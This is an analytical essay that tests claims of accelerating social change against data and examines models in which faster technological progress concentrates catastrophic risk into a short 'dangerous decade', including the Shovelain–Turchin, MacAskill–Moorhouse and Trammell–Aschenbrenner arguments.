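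The hashtag figures cover only three years on one platform, whose design was changing at the time. The longer records of books and films make the general trend more believable, but Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found no clear acceleration in Wikipedia page views or in citations of scientific papers. Interest in news and entertainment may now rise and fade faster, while interest in more lasting knowledge does not. A government deciding how to regulate a technology probably depends more on interest in lasting knowledge, since laws take months or years to pass.

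In *Social Acceleration* (2005, English translation 2013), the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa offers a broader theory that separates faster technology from faster social change and from a faster pace of life. Rosa argues that faster technology doesn't give people more free time when the number of things they do grows by a larger factor than the time each one takes shrinks. Ten letters at ten minutes each take 100 minutes, but thirty emails at five minutes each take 150. Competition encourages people to do more, because a firm or worker who uses the saved time to rest can fall behind one who uses it to work.

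Rosa defines faster social change as past experience becoming a worse guide to the future. In his account, jobs and family arrangements once lasted for generations, later for a single lifetime, and now often for less. He also expects politics to fall behind the economy, because negotiation and voting are hard to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on a similar difference in speed when they imagine a century of technological progress happening in a decade.

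The mismatch is plausible, but American data don't support a continuous rise in upheaval. The median worker had been with the same employer for 3.5 years in 1983, 4.6 years in 2014 and 3.9 years in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The divorce rate fell from 5.3 per thousand people in 1981 to 2.4 in 2022. An ageing workforce and fewer marriages explain some of this, but if jobs and marriages were ending ever faster, at least one of these figures should probably reflect it.

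### The Great Acceleration and its slowdown

The best-known graphs of accelerating social change are the 24 in *The Trajectory of the Anthropocene* (2015) by Will Steffen and colleagues. Half show human activity since 1750, including population, energy use, fertiliser and tourism, and the rest show changes in the natural world, including greenhouse gases, fish catches and forest loss. Most of the curves turn sharply upward around 1950, and Steffen and colleagues call the period since then the Great Acceleration.

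Steady growth would also make these graphs curve upward, but the growth rate did rise around 1950. Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew about 1.8% a year from 1913 to 1950 and 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973. Growth then fell to around 3% and has stayed roughly there, so by this measure the Great Acceleration was a single increase in the growth rate that later partly reversed.

In *Slowdown* (2020), the geographer Danny Dorling argues that most of these trends have been slowing for decades. He plots each quantity against its yearly change, so a slowdown appears as a curve that bends back towards zero change. He finds this pattern in fertility, population growth, American student debt and the number of new Wikipedia articles, among others. His test for a slowdown is demanding, because if a growing quantity adds less each year than it did the year before, its percentage growth must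 be falling too.

Dorling chose which series to include, and his book predates the AI boom, so it is no guide to computing or AI investment today. It is more convincing on population growth, which has slowed since the late 1960s and affects many of the other series. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels also fit his argument. The Global Carbon Project estimates that they grew by about 3% a year in the 2000s but by less than 1% a year over the past decade.

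Dorling calls temperature "the catastrophic exception". Human activity was warming the planet by about 0.27 °C per decade in 2015–2024, according to Piers Forster and colleagues, compared with about 0.2 °C in the late twentieth century. A danger can keep growing faster even after growth in the activity causing it has slowed. Emissions are growing more slowly, but they are still close to their highest level ever, and carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere.

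### Whether new ideas still displace old ones

If science were speeding up, one might expect new discoveries to make older work obsolete more often. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported the opposite in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), based on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They looked at the works that cited each paper, or the sources behind it, within five years of publication. Their index is

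CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the sources. A paper that makes its sources irrelevant scores close to 1, and one that confirms them scores close to −1. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell by 92% in the social sciences and 100% in the physical sciences.

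*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributes the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later work can be counted as citing its sources, so B and R are both 0 and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. The critics checked random samples of such entries against the original documents and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did contain references. If old records are missing references more often than new ones, the average score will fall even if science hasn't changed. Park and colleagues had tested their result by shuffling citations at random, but each paper kept its recorded number of references, so the shuffling left the errors in place.

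Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that the decline remains when a statistical model accounts for papers with no recorded references. In one such model, the average score for papers in 1969 is 0.013 lower than at the start of the series, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But in the same model, papers with no recorded references score 0.69 higher than others. A fall in their share from 10% to 5% would by itself lower the average by about 0.034, more than twice the estimated decline up to 1969. Disruptiveness has probably fallen, but the original figures greatly overstate the decline.

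Even the original result suggests that breakthroughs have continued at a roughly steady pace. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew greatly, which also fits the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

### Which series are speeding up

Several of the data series below cover only a few years, and some of the clearest accelerations ended long ago. A technology can reach most countries quickly while networks, firms and governments change at their usual pace.

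| Series | Period | Growth or rate of change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| World computing capacity | 1986–2007 | 58% a year on average, fastest in the 1990s | No lasting acceleration |
| Two-way telecommunication capacity | 1986–2007 | From 8% to 62% a year | Speeding up |
| International internet bandwidth | 2008–2026 | From 68% to 23% a year | Slowing, then steady since 2025 |
| International internet traffic | 2011–2026 | From 39% to 24% a year | Slowing |
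| Arrival of new technologies in a country | Inventions since about 1780 | Lags shrink by about 1% per year of invention | Speeding up |
| Depth of use outside the West, relative to the West | Inventions since about 1780 | Falls by 0.5% per year of invention | Falling behind, except perhaps for mobile networks |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | 2023–2026 | Doubled every 6–10 months, then grew about 12% in under five months | Slowing |
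| US firms using AI | November 2025–July 2026 | From 18% to 22% of firms | Rising, too short to judge |
| Time a hashtag stays in Twitter's top 50 | 2013–2016 | Falls by 12% a year | Speeding up |
| World output | Since 1913 | 1.8%, then 4.9%, now around 3% a year | Stepped up, then slowed |
| Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels | Since 2000 | From about 3% to under 1% a year | Slowing |
| Human-caused warming | Since the late twentieth century | From about 0.2 to 0.27 °C per decade | Speeding up |
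| Highly disruptive papers per year | 1945–2010 | Roughly constant number | Steady, though the data are disputed |

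## Whether faster progress packs catastrophic risk into fewer years

Most social and economic trends aren't accelerating, but a single accelerating trend, such as access to the means of killing millions of people, might be enough for a catastrophe. Shovelain and Turchin used this idea to calculate that a "dangerous decade", in which the chance of a global catastrophe would rise from negligible to overwhelming, could begin as early as the 2020s.

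### The dangerous decade

Shovelain and Turchin use the word "agent" for any person or organisation with access to a dangerous technology. Each agent has the same small chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With n agents, the world gets through one year with probability (1 − p)^n. If n stays the same for T years, the total chance of catastrophe is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

Falling prices raise n, the number of agents. Shovelain and Turchin assume that n grows exponentially, as the performance of computer chips has, with a doubling time of two years. They add that n could grow faster than prices fall. They estimate that, because American wealth is so unequal, halving a product's price makes it affordable to about three times as many people. If prices halved every two years, n would double about every 15 months.

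Their example starts with one agent and a p of 1 in 100,000. The total chance of catastrophe rises from 1.4% in 2020 to 37% in 2026 and 98.7% in 2030. They label the years as illustrative.

The draft is unfinished. One of its equations consists of four question marks, and the text still contains the authors' questions to each other. A note on the version that Shovelain and Turchin later posted online says that work ended in 2018 and that accumulated risk grows "hyper-exponentially".

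Two errors make the draft's window too early and too short. When the number of agents is growing, the chance of surviving each year depends on the number that year, and the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of these yearly chances. The draft includes this formula, but beside it is a query about why one can't simply put the growing number into the equation for a constant n. The draft's curve does that, so it applies the final number of agents to all the earlier years. The curve also uses e^(0.5t) for the number of agents, which doubles every 1.4 years instead of every two.

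The table corrects both errors and leaves the other assumptions unchanged.

| | Total chance reaches 10% | Total chance reaches 90% | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve in the draft | 2023 | 2029 | 5.5 years |
| Corrected curve | 2034 | 2043 | 8.9 years |

The window is still shorter than a decade, but it comes more than ten years later. In the corrected version, the total chance reaches 10% at about 3,700 agents and 90% at about 80,000.

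The draft also has a more extreme version in which each agent's technology becomes more dangerous, and the total chance of catastrophe rises from 2% to near certainty in about ten months. This version deserves no weight, because each agent's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe passes 100% before the end of the third year. The draft includes a query about whether the formula should prevent that.

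### Four and a half doublings

A cleaner version of the model doesn't need agents at all. Let the hazard rate h start at h₀ and double every D years. Adding up the hazard over t years gives

H = h₀ × (D / ln 2) × (2^(t/D) − 1)

and the total chance of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H). That chance is 10% when H is 0.105 and 90% when H is 2.303, which is 21.9 times as much. Once the hazard is well above its starting level, H doubles each time the hazard does, and it takes 4.45 doublings to rise 21.9-fold.

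The starting level has dropped out of the result. A starting hazard one-tenth as high delays the whole window by 3.3 doublings, because 2^3.3 is about 10, but doesn't make it any longer. (The result is exact only for a small starting hazard. If the hazard is already 1% a year and doubles every two years, the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.1 doublings.)

| Hazard doubles every | Time from 10% to 90% | Delay if the starting hazard is a tenth as high |
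|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 2 years | 8.9 years | 6.6 years |
| 8 years | 36 years | 27 years |
| 20 years | 89 years | 66 years |

The claim about hyper-exponential growth also needs correcting. Under the formula, the total chance of catastrophe grows exponentially as long as it is small, roughly doubling whenever the hazard doubles. The chance of survival does fall faster than exponentially, but this matters only once the hazard is large.

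Even if most of the risk will fall within a nine-year window, the timing of that window may be very hard to predict. Estimates of the present hazard from engineered diseases or AI could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. With a two-year doubling time, an error that large shifts the estimated window by 20 years, more than twice its length.

By the same arithmetic, dangers that grow equally fast don't necessarily arrive together. If two hazards both double every two years, their windows overlap only if one hazard is less than about 22 times the other. Above that ratio, the total chance of catastrophe from the larger hazard passes 90% before the chance from the smaller one reaches 10%. A hazard that starts lower can catch up if it grows faster.

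Most of the concentration of risk comes from exponential growth in the hazard, and acceleration adds less. Suppose that once the total chance of catastrophe reaches 10%, the hazard next doubles in two years. If every later doubling also takes two years, the total takes 8.9 years to reach 90%. If each doubling takes only 71% as long as the one before (a B of 0.5), it takes 6.5 years, about a quarter less. A large change in speed matters more. If the hazard followed world output, the window would be about ten weeks under Hanson's next growth mode and more than a century under the smoother transition that Johansen and Sornette describe.

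### The quantity that has to double

The 4.45 doublings are doublings of the hazard. A doubling in transistors per chip, or in the length of task an AI model can complete, doesn't show that the hazard has doubled. The hazard from misuse depends on how many people have access to a technology, how many of them try to use it for harm, how often an attempt works, and how often a successful attack spreads worldwide. Cheaper equipment directly affects only the first of these and may have very little effect on the others.

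Suppose the hazard doubles each time computing power grows 16-fold. If chip performance doubles every two years, the hazard doubles every eight, and the window lasts 36 years. If the hazard instead rose in proportion to AI time horizons, which have recently doubled about every four months, the window would last 18 months. Nobody has measured either relation, so the length of the window is much less certain than the growth of the technology.

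Shovelain and Turchin rely on such substitutes. Their main evidence on biology is that the price of reading a genome fell "tens of millions of times" in two decades. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, it fell closer to 100,000-fold, from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 in the late 2010s. Both figures measure the cost of reading DNA. Making a dangerous virus also requires building it, keeping it alive and testing it, which take skills that cheap sequencing doesn't provide.

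Their other example, computer viruses, supports the first half of the argument better than the second. By their figures, the number of new malicious programs rose from one a year around 1980 to a million a day in the 2010s, doubling roughly every 14 months for more than thirty years. Access to a cheap technology can evidently produce exponential growth in attempts at harm. But the danger to computer networks can hardly have grown in proportion, because the networks still work. Defenders used the same technology to detect and block malicious programs, and many new programs were small variations on old ones.

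### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also arrives at a short window, but starts from the pace of technology in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that a century of progress will follow within a decade once AI matches human researchers. In a short restatement, they add that the acceleration may begin before 2030.

The calculation uses the extended form of Jones's research equation, with λ (the gain from extra researchers) at 0.75 and β (the growing difficulty of finding ideas) at 2.4. Making progress ten times as fast requires 21.5 times as much research effort, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so research effort must grow by 40% a year to maintain the pace, compared with 4% now. After ten years the total increase is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620-fold.

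Human researchers could never multiply that fast, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could. In their conservative scenario, companies can't make training runs any larger and AI doesn't speed up its own development. Total AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, thanks to better algorithms and more chips to run the models. That is a ten-million-fold rise in ten years, which by their equation produces more than three centuries' worth of progress. In their aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year.

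Research also needs laboratories, materials and time, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise their requirement to 10,000-fold. They argue that a large AI workforce would design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also point out that mathematics and computer science could provide the century of progress even if medicine stood still.

MacAskill and Moorhouse include a more serious objection in a footnote, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. AI researchers might first finish the work that can be done in parallel, leaving mostly experiments that have to happen one after another. Progress might then rise only with the logarithm of research effort, in which case a ten-million-fold increase in effort would raise annual productivity growth from 1.5% to about 20%. That is still 13 times the present rate, but the calculation leaves out the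 growing difficulty of finding ideas, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their case is no longer clear under this assumption. Their estimate therefore depends heavily on how much research can happen in parallel, which can't be determined from past data because the number of researchers has never grown by nearly that much.

Fitting a century of progress into a decade causes a one-time tenfold increase in the yearly risk of catastrophe. The total risk stays the same as long as speed doesn't change how dangerous each step of that progress is. In Shovelain and Turchin's doubling model, the yearly risk keeps rising and reaches about 80% by the end of a nine-year window.

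MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years, but they don't estimate how large it will be. Some of the dangers they describe could arise even if no more people gained dangerous technology. A country that developed an effective missile defence could attack without fearing retaliation, and rivals who saw this coming might strike first. A leading power that expected a competitor to overtake it could start a war while it was still ahead. Faster progress would make both situations more common, because countries would overtake each other more often and have to make decisions sooner. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a riskier course.

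Other dangers come from manufacturing. By one calculation, a large aircraft hangar could hold a deadly drone, the size of a large beetle, for every person on Earth. An industrial base many times larger could build many times more nuclear weapons. These dangers would grow with factories and energy supply, so they might arrive well after the dangers that depend only on software.

### Cities that need innovation ever more often

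In another argument, the danger comes from having to innovate more and more often. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes using the formula

Y = Y₀ × N^β

where N is the population, Y is something the city produces or uses, Y₀ is a constant, and β sets how fast Y rises with size. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the research equation.) If β is 1, a city twice as large has twice as much of Y. They found a β of 1.27 for new patents and 1.12 for total wages in the United States, so larger cities had more of both per person. They also had more serious crime (1.16) and new AIDS cases (1.23). Road surface in German cities had a β of 0.83, since larger cities need less road per person. Even walking speed rose slightly with city size.

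The danger appears when they turn this into a theory of growth. A city spends part of its resources on maintaining its existing population and uses the rest to grow:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E) × N^β − (R/E) × N

where R is the yearly cost of maintaining one person and E is the cost of adding one. If β is above 1 and the city is large enough to cover its upkeep, the population reaches infinity in finite time. Resources run out first, so the city stagnates or collapses unless a major innovation changes the constants and restarts the curve. The new curve has its own singular date, and the time available before it shrinks in proportion to 1/N^(β−1). According to the Santa Fe Institute, Geoffrey West, one of the paper's authors, told a conference that people would eventually need the equivalent of an industrial revolution every year.

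That conclusion requires an enormous population, because with β at 1.2, the population has to grow 32-fold to halve the time between innovations. The UN's projected rise to a peak of 10.3 billion people would shorten the interval by less than 5%. If each interval carries the same risk of failure, the yearly risk would rise by only about 5%.

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, extend the theory to a civilisation that the internet has joined into one virtual city. They expect "burnout" when the time between necessary innovations becomes shorter than the time needed to produce one. They also suggest, while acknowledging that this is speculative, that contact between AI systems could raise β. If AI agents counted as inhabitants, a thousandfold increase in their number would cut the time between necessary innovations to a quarter, even with β at 1.2. This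 version of the theory could therefore produce a short window without any growth in human population. But nobody has shown that AI agents add to an economy's output or upkeep in the way people add to a city's.

Wong and Bartlett argue that a civilisation with β between 1 and 2 could survive indefinitely by meeting every deadline, because the shrinking intervals between deadlines add up to an infinite time. This is true if each cycle adds the same number of people. If the population instead doubles in each cycle, the intervals add up to a finite time for any β above 1. With β at 1.2, the intervals together last less than eight times as long as the first.

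The evidence that cities follow these power laws is weaker than the original results suggested:

- In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011), the statistician Cosma Shalizi found that output per person does rise with the size of American cities, but that a power law predicts it no better than many other formulas. City totals make the fit look much closer than it is for output per person.
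- *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) tested many definitions of a city in England and Wales. Most indicators rose in proportion to population, a β of 1, whichever boundaries the researchers used.
- *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) describes a case in which the choice of boundary changed whether large or small American cities appeared greener.

The predicted singularity depends on the choice of formula. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013), a later defence of the theory, shows that output could rise with the logarithm of city size, which would produce accelerating growth without a singularity. The paper also acknowledges that real cities grow in more complicated ways than the equation allows. Most of the data compare different cities at about the same time, so they are poor evidence of how a single city changes as it grows.

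### Stresses that fail together

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon reached a similar conclusion without assuming a singularity. In *Synchronous Failure*, a speech from the early 2000s, he named five growing stresses: population growth, environmental damage, energy shortages, disease and the gap between rich and poor. He argued that these were more dangerous because societies were becoming more closely connected, so damage in one place could spread quickly to others, and because small groups were gaining the power to kill more people. He feared that several systems would fail at once and overwhelm society's ability to adapt.

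If major shocks became more frequent, overlaps between them would increase even faster, which could concentrate risk. Suppose the world suffers a major shock once every 25 years on average and takes five years to recover. If shocks are independent, there is an 18% chance that another will begin before recovery from the last is complete, and such overlaps happen about once in 140 years. If shocks come every five years on average, the chance is 63%, and overlaps happen about once in eight years. A fivefold rise in shocks therefore produces a 17-fold rise in overlaps. While overlaps remain rare, their frequency rises with the square of the frequency of shocks, so if shocks became twice as common every ten years, overlaps would become twice as common every five.

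*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* projects 19 indicators to 2075 under five disaster scenarios, including a world war, uncontrolled AI and the escape of synthetic organisms. The modelled world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years, but not from several in quick succession around the middle of the period. If the disasters also amplify one another modestly, three to five of them put the economy on a path to human extinction. However, the model assumes both how much each disaster slows growth and how strongly the disasters amplify one another. It illustrates how much the outcome depends on the amplification, but provides no evidence of how strong the amplification would be.

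The stresses Homer-Dixon described have not all grown as he expected. He put deaths from tuberculosis at three million a year and considered the possibility that 10% of people in India and China would become infected with HIV. The World Health Organization now puts tuberculosis deaths at about 1.2 million a year, AIDS deaths have fallen by more than half since 2004, and HIV infection rates in both countries have stayed far below 10%. He described American oil and gas production as being in advanced decline, but American oil output has since more than doubled. His concern about connected systems has held up better. The financial crisis of 2008 spread from American mortgages to banks and trade around the world, and the pandemic of 2020 disrupted health, travel and manufacturing at the same time. These events show that shocks can cross from one system to another, though two cases are too few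 to establish that such shocks are becoming more frequent.

### What past disasters can show

The absence of a global catastrophe so far is almost no evidence about whether the hazard is doubling. Suppose the hazard is now 1% a year and has been doubling every two years. The total chance of a catastrophe in all earlier years is about 3%. A world on this path would probably have no catastrophe until shortly before the window opens, so any useful evidence has to come from smaller disasters and near misses.

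The record of nuclear close calls doesn't show a steep rise in their frequency. MacAskill and Moorhouse remark that a century compressed into a decade would bring more than one nuclear close call a year. That implies more than ten in the actual century, but not whether they became more frequent. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) lists 13 occasions on which states came close to using nuclear weapons by mistake or in a crisis. Four date from 1962, five from 1973 to 1983, and four from 1991 to 2002. If the rate had doubled every two years, almost all of them would have come at the end of the period. But governments keep such incidents secret, so the record is probably least complete for the most recent years.

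The record of wars is also too short to show a clear trend. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset analysed 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. He found that the relative peace since 1945 was within the range that chance could produce, and that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant change. A modest rise in the frequency of large wars would therefore be just as hard to detect as a fall.

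Infectious disease provides better evidence of an increase, though not of rapid doubling. In *Global Trends in Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2008), Kate Jones and colleagues identified 335 emergences of new or newly important diseases between 1940 and 2004. The number rose over time even after they adjusted for greater research effort, but it peaked in the 1980s, around the start of the HIV pandemic. Most of these diseases came from animals or from growing drug resistance, so the series is weak evidence about engineered viruses.

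Attacks by small groups haven't grown steadily deadlier either. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and no terrorist attack in the following 25 years has killed more. If the number of people a small group could kill had doubled every two years, it would have risen more than 5,000-fold in that time. The ability may have grown without anyone using it, since few groups want to kill as many people as possible. But the hazard also depends on people's willingness to attack, and this record doesn't suggest that the hazard has been doubling every two years.

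None of these series measures the hazard from engineered diseases or advanced AI, where rapid growth is most plausible. A consistent count of near misses could reveal it. If there were 100 near misses for every catastrophe and the catastrophe hazard were now 1% a year, we would expect about one near miss a year.

| | Next two years | Years three and four | Years five and six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses if the hazard is steady | 2 | 2 | 2 |
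| Near misses if it doubles every two years | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The difference would be clear after six years, but on the doubling path there would be an 18% chance that a catastrophe had already happened. The count of near misses would be useful only if their definition stayed the same and laboratories reported accidents as readily at the end as at the beginning, because better reporting would otherwise look like a rising hazard.

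### What could keep the hazard from doubling

The same technology that creates the danger can also improve defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stocks of advanced protective equipment and systems that detect new diseases early. If attempted attacks double every two years and the share that gets past the defences halves every three, the hazard doubles every six years, and the window lengthens from 9 years to 27. If the share also halves every two years, the hazard stays constant, and if the share halves faster than that, the hazard falls. To keep the hazard from rising, defenders have to improve at least as quickly as the number of attacks grows, but they don't need to start ahead.

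They may have trouble doing so because an attacker can use a new method as soon as it works, whereas a defence often has to reach most of the population. An engineered virus needs one successful release, but disinfecting the air in a country's buildings means installing lamps in millions of rooms. Drones may also favour the attacker because building a swarm is currently much cheaper than protecting against one, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note.

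Controls on access can limit the number of agents. Shovelain and Turchin propose a global system that would license a limited number of them, detect dangerous activity early and enforce its rules everywhere. It could grow out of a stronger UN, the dominance of one country, or a superintelligent AI, though they acknowledge that the last two would bring serious risks. A control that permanently cuts access by nine-tenths delays the window by only 3.3 doublings, because the remaining agents keep multiplying. To hold the hazard steady, the controls have to become twice as strict with every doubling.

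Access to a dangerous technology can grow very slowly, as it has with nuclear weapons. One country had them in 1945, five by 1964 and nine today, a doubling about every 25 years on average, although the physics has been widely known for decades. Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium are hard to produce and fairly easy to monitor, and most countries have promised not to build weapons. A biological agent that can reproduce, or an AI model that people can copy, doesn't have the same bottleneck, so the nuclear precedent is more encouraging for technologies that need large factories or rare materials.

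A hazard can also stop growing because everyone likely to use a technology already has it. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the destructive power of the world's explosives rose 10,000-fold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. That is a doubling every four or five years. Since the peak, the number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 to about 12,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The table shows how a ceiling affects the window when the hazard doubles every two years until it reaches that ceiling.

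| Highest hazard rate | Total chance when the hazard stops rising | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 9 years |
| 20% a year | 44% | 14 years |
| 5% a year | 13% | 44 years |
| 1% a year | 3% | 220 years |

Catastrophic risk is therefore concentrated in a single decade only if the annual risk keeps doubling until catastrophe is likely within a few years. If the annual risk levels off at 1%, the total risk still becomes very large over time, but it is spread over centuries, which leaves many chances to reduce it. No known limit guarantees that the annual risk will stay that low. Probably few people want to cause mass death, which would limit deliberate attacks, but accidents could keep increasing as more people do dangerous work.

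Finally, a smaller disaster could interrupt the process. Shovelain and Turchin cite an estimate that disasters too small to cause extinction are two to three times as likely as extinction-level ones. If any smaller disaster would stop technological progress and remove the danger, one would come before an extinction-level disaster in two-thirds to three-quarters of cases. But stopping progress wouldn't remove the technology people already have. If progress stopped when the total chance of catastrophe in the corrected model had reached 10%, the hazard would stay at about 3.7% a year, which gives a 50% chance of catastrophe over the following 19 years.

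A smaller disaster could still serve as a warning. If it is two to three times as likely as the largest kind, it typically comes one to one and a half doublings earlier. That gives governments two to three years to respond if the hazard doubles every two years, but only four to six months if it doubles every four months. Shovelain and Turchin add that when the number of agents grows fast enough, many smaller disasters could strike at once and together amount to a global one.

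## Whether a shorter dangerous period is safer or more dangerous

Shortening a dangerous period raises the yearly risk, but whether it also raises the total risk depends on the source of the danger. If the danger comes from living with a hazardous technology, a shorter period means less exposure. If it comes from developing new technologies, the world has to get through the same developments however fast they come, and rushing may make each one more dangerous.

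### Time, steps and speed

Bostrom distinguished state risk from transition risk in *Superintelligence*, and Toby Ord uses the distinction in *The Precipice* (2020). State risk builds up with the time spent in a dangerous condition, such as a standoff between nuclear powers. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes with each step of progress, however long the step takes. Bostrom compares this to crossing a minefield, where running does not reduce the danger.

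Suppose a dangerous stretch of progress takes 50 years to cross and carries a 1% risk a year, for a total risk of about 39%. The table shows what happens if the world crosses the same stretch in ten years.

| What the yearly risk depends on | Yearly hazard on the fast crossing | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time only (state risk) | 1% | 10% |
| Steps taken (transition risk) | 5% | 39% |
| The square of speed | 25% | 92% |

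The last row could apply if companies released new systems five times as often but had no more people to test them. All three rows follow from one formula:

total risk = 1 − e^(−0.5 × v^(ζ − 1))

Here v is the speed relative to the slow crossing, and the yearly risk is proportional to v^ζ, where ζ is 0, 1 and 2 in the three rows. Going faster is safer if ζ is below 1 and more dangerous if it is above 1.

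A real transition would probably involve both state risk and risk that rises with speed. If four-fifths of the hazard on the slow crossing is state risk and the rest grows with the square of speed, doubling the speed lowers the total risk from 39% to 33%. Going five times as fast raises it to 44%, and going at half speed raises it to 57%. There is a safest speed, and the world could be moving slower or faster than that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

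### How growth could pay for safety

The reasoning behind that conclusion is set out in an earlier version of the paper. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. They begin with pure state risk, where the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. Technology passes through each level once, so the total hazard is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

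cumulative hazard = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Faster progress reduces the time spent at each level of technology. This lowers the total risk even if the next technologies are more dangerous than today's, because the world would have to pass through them anyway. Stopping progress is the worst choice in this model, since the present hazard would then continue forever and eventually cause a catastrophe. But the benefit of speed depends on technology eventually making the world safe. If the hazard never falls far enough, a catastrophe is certain whether or not progress temporarily accelerates.

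Their second model gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. People can consume everything that technology allows, or only a fraction x of it. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning risky kinds of production. The hazard rate is

δ = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant, α measures how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and β measures how well restraint works. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α. A society that kept its consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety would then become safer.

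A planner chooses x to maximise people's expected welfare and may care little about the distant future. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth so much that the planner gives up none of it for safety. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and staying alive becomes relatively more valuable, so the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety. The hazard rises and then falls, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar rise and fall for inequality. With such a planner, growth lowers risk in two ways. It shortens the time spent at each level, and it brings forward the years in which people are rich enough to give up consumption for safety.

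In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, and they use 1.5, a central estimate from economics. In their simulation, technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard is now about 0.1% a year and peaks in about 25 years. The chance of long-term survival is 65%.

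A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. A permanent doubling of the pace would raise it much further, to 81% or more, because it would halve the time spent at every level of technology and so at least halve the cumulative hazard.

This requires enormous spending on safety. In the long run of the simulation, the share of potential output that people consume falls by 1.2% a year. After a century, they would give up at least 70% of what they could consume. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this a great underestimate of the relevant spending because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of measures against smaller disasters. But even a thousand times Ord's figure would be only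 0.1% of output.

There is some evidence that richer societies spend more on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) mentions the growing share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. But health spending mostly protects the people who pay for it. A country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, so this kind of spending may not rise with wealth in the same way.

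### When faster growth fails to help

The first condition is that protection speeds up along with the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. The hazard is A × x, where x now stands for the effect of those measures and falls as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard falls as (1 + t)^−1.5 and adds up to a finite total, which leaves some chance of survival. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard falls only as (1 + t)^−0.5 and the total is infinite, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain.

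Another condition is good policy, which rivalry could prevent. A commenter in a forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argues that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that protection might never come if people permanently set the values of powerful AI systems before they recognise the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slowing down could reduce risk after a severe and lasting policy failure. They also cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that present policy is far from optimal even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future.

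The 2020 version of the model treated consumption as the cause of the risk. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the growth of technology is a more plausible cause. The 2024 version largely meets this objection by making the hazard depend on technology. But it still assumes that giving up consumption can make any technology safe enough. Aschenbrenner himself warned in the early version that averting a catastrophe might be impossible if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy.

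Transition risk changes the conclusion again. If people do nothing to reduce it, faster progress is safer only when ζ is below 1, as in the table. But if they are already giving up consumption for safety, they respond to faster progress by giving up more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a brief acceleration then lowers the total as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β at 3 and γ at 2, the limit is 4, so moving faster would lower the total risk even if the yearly risk rose with the square of speed. In the fifty-year example, the paper's formula gives a total risk of about 20% for the fast crossing instead of 92%, ignoring any change in how much people value the future.

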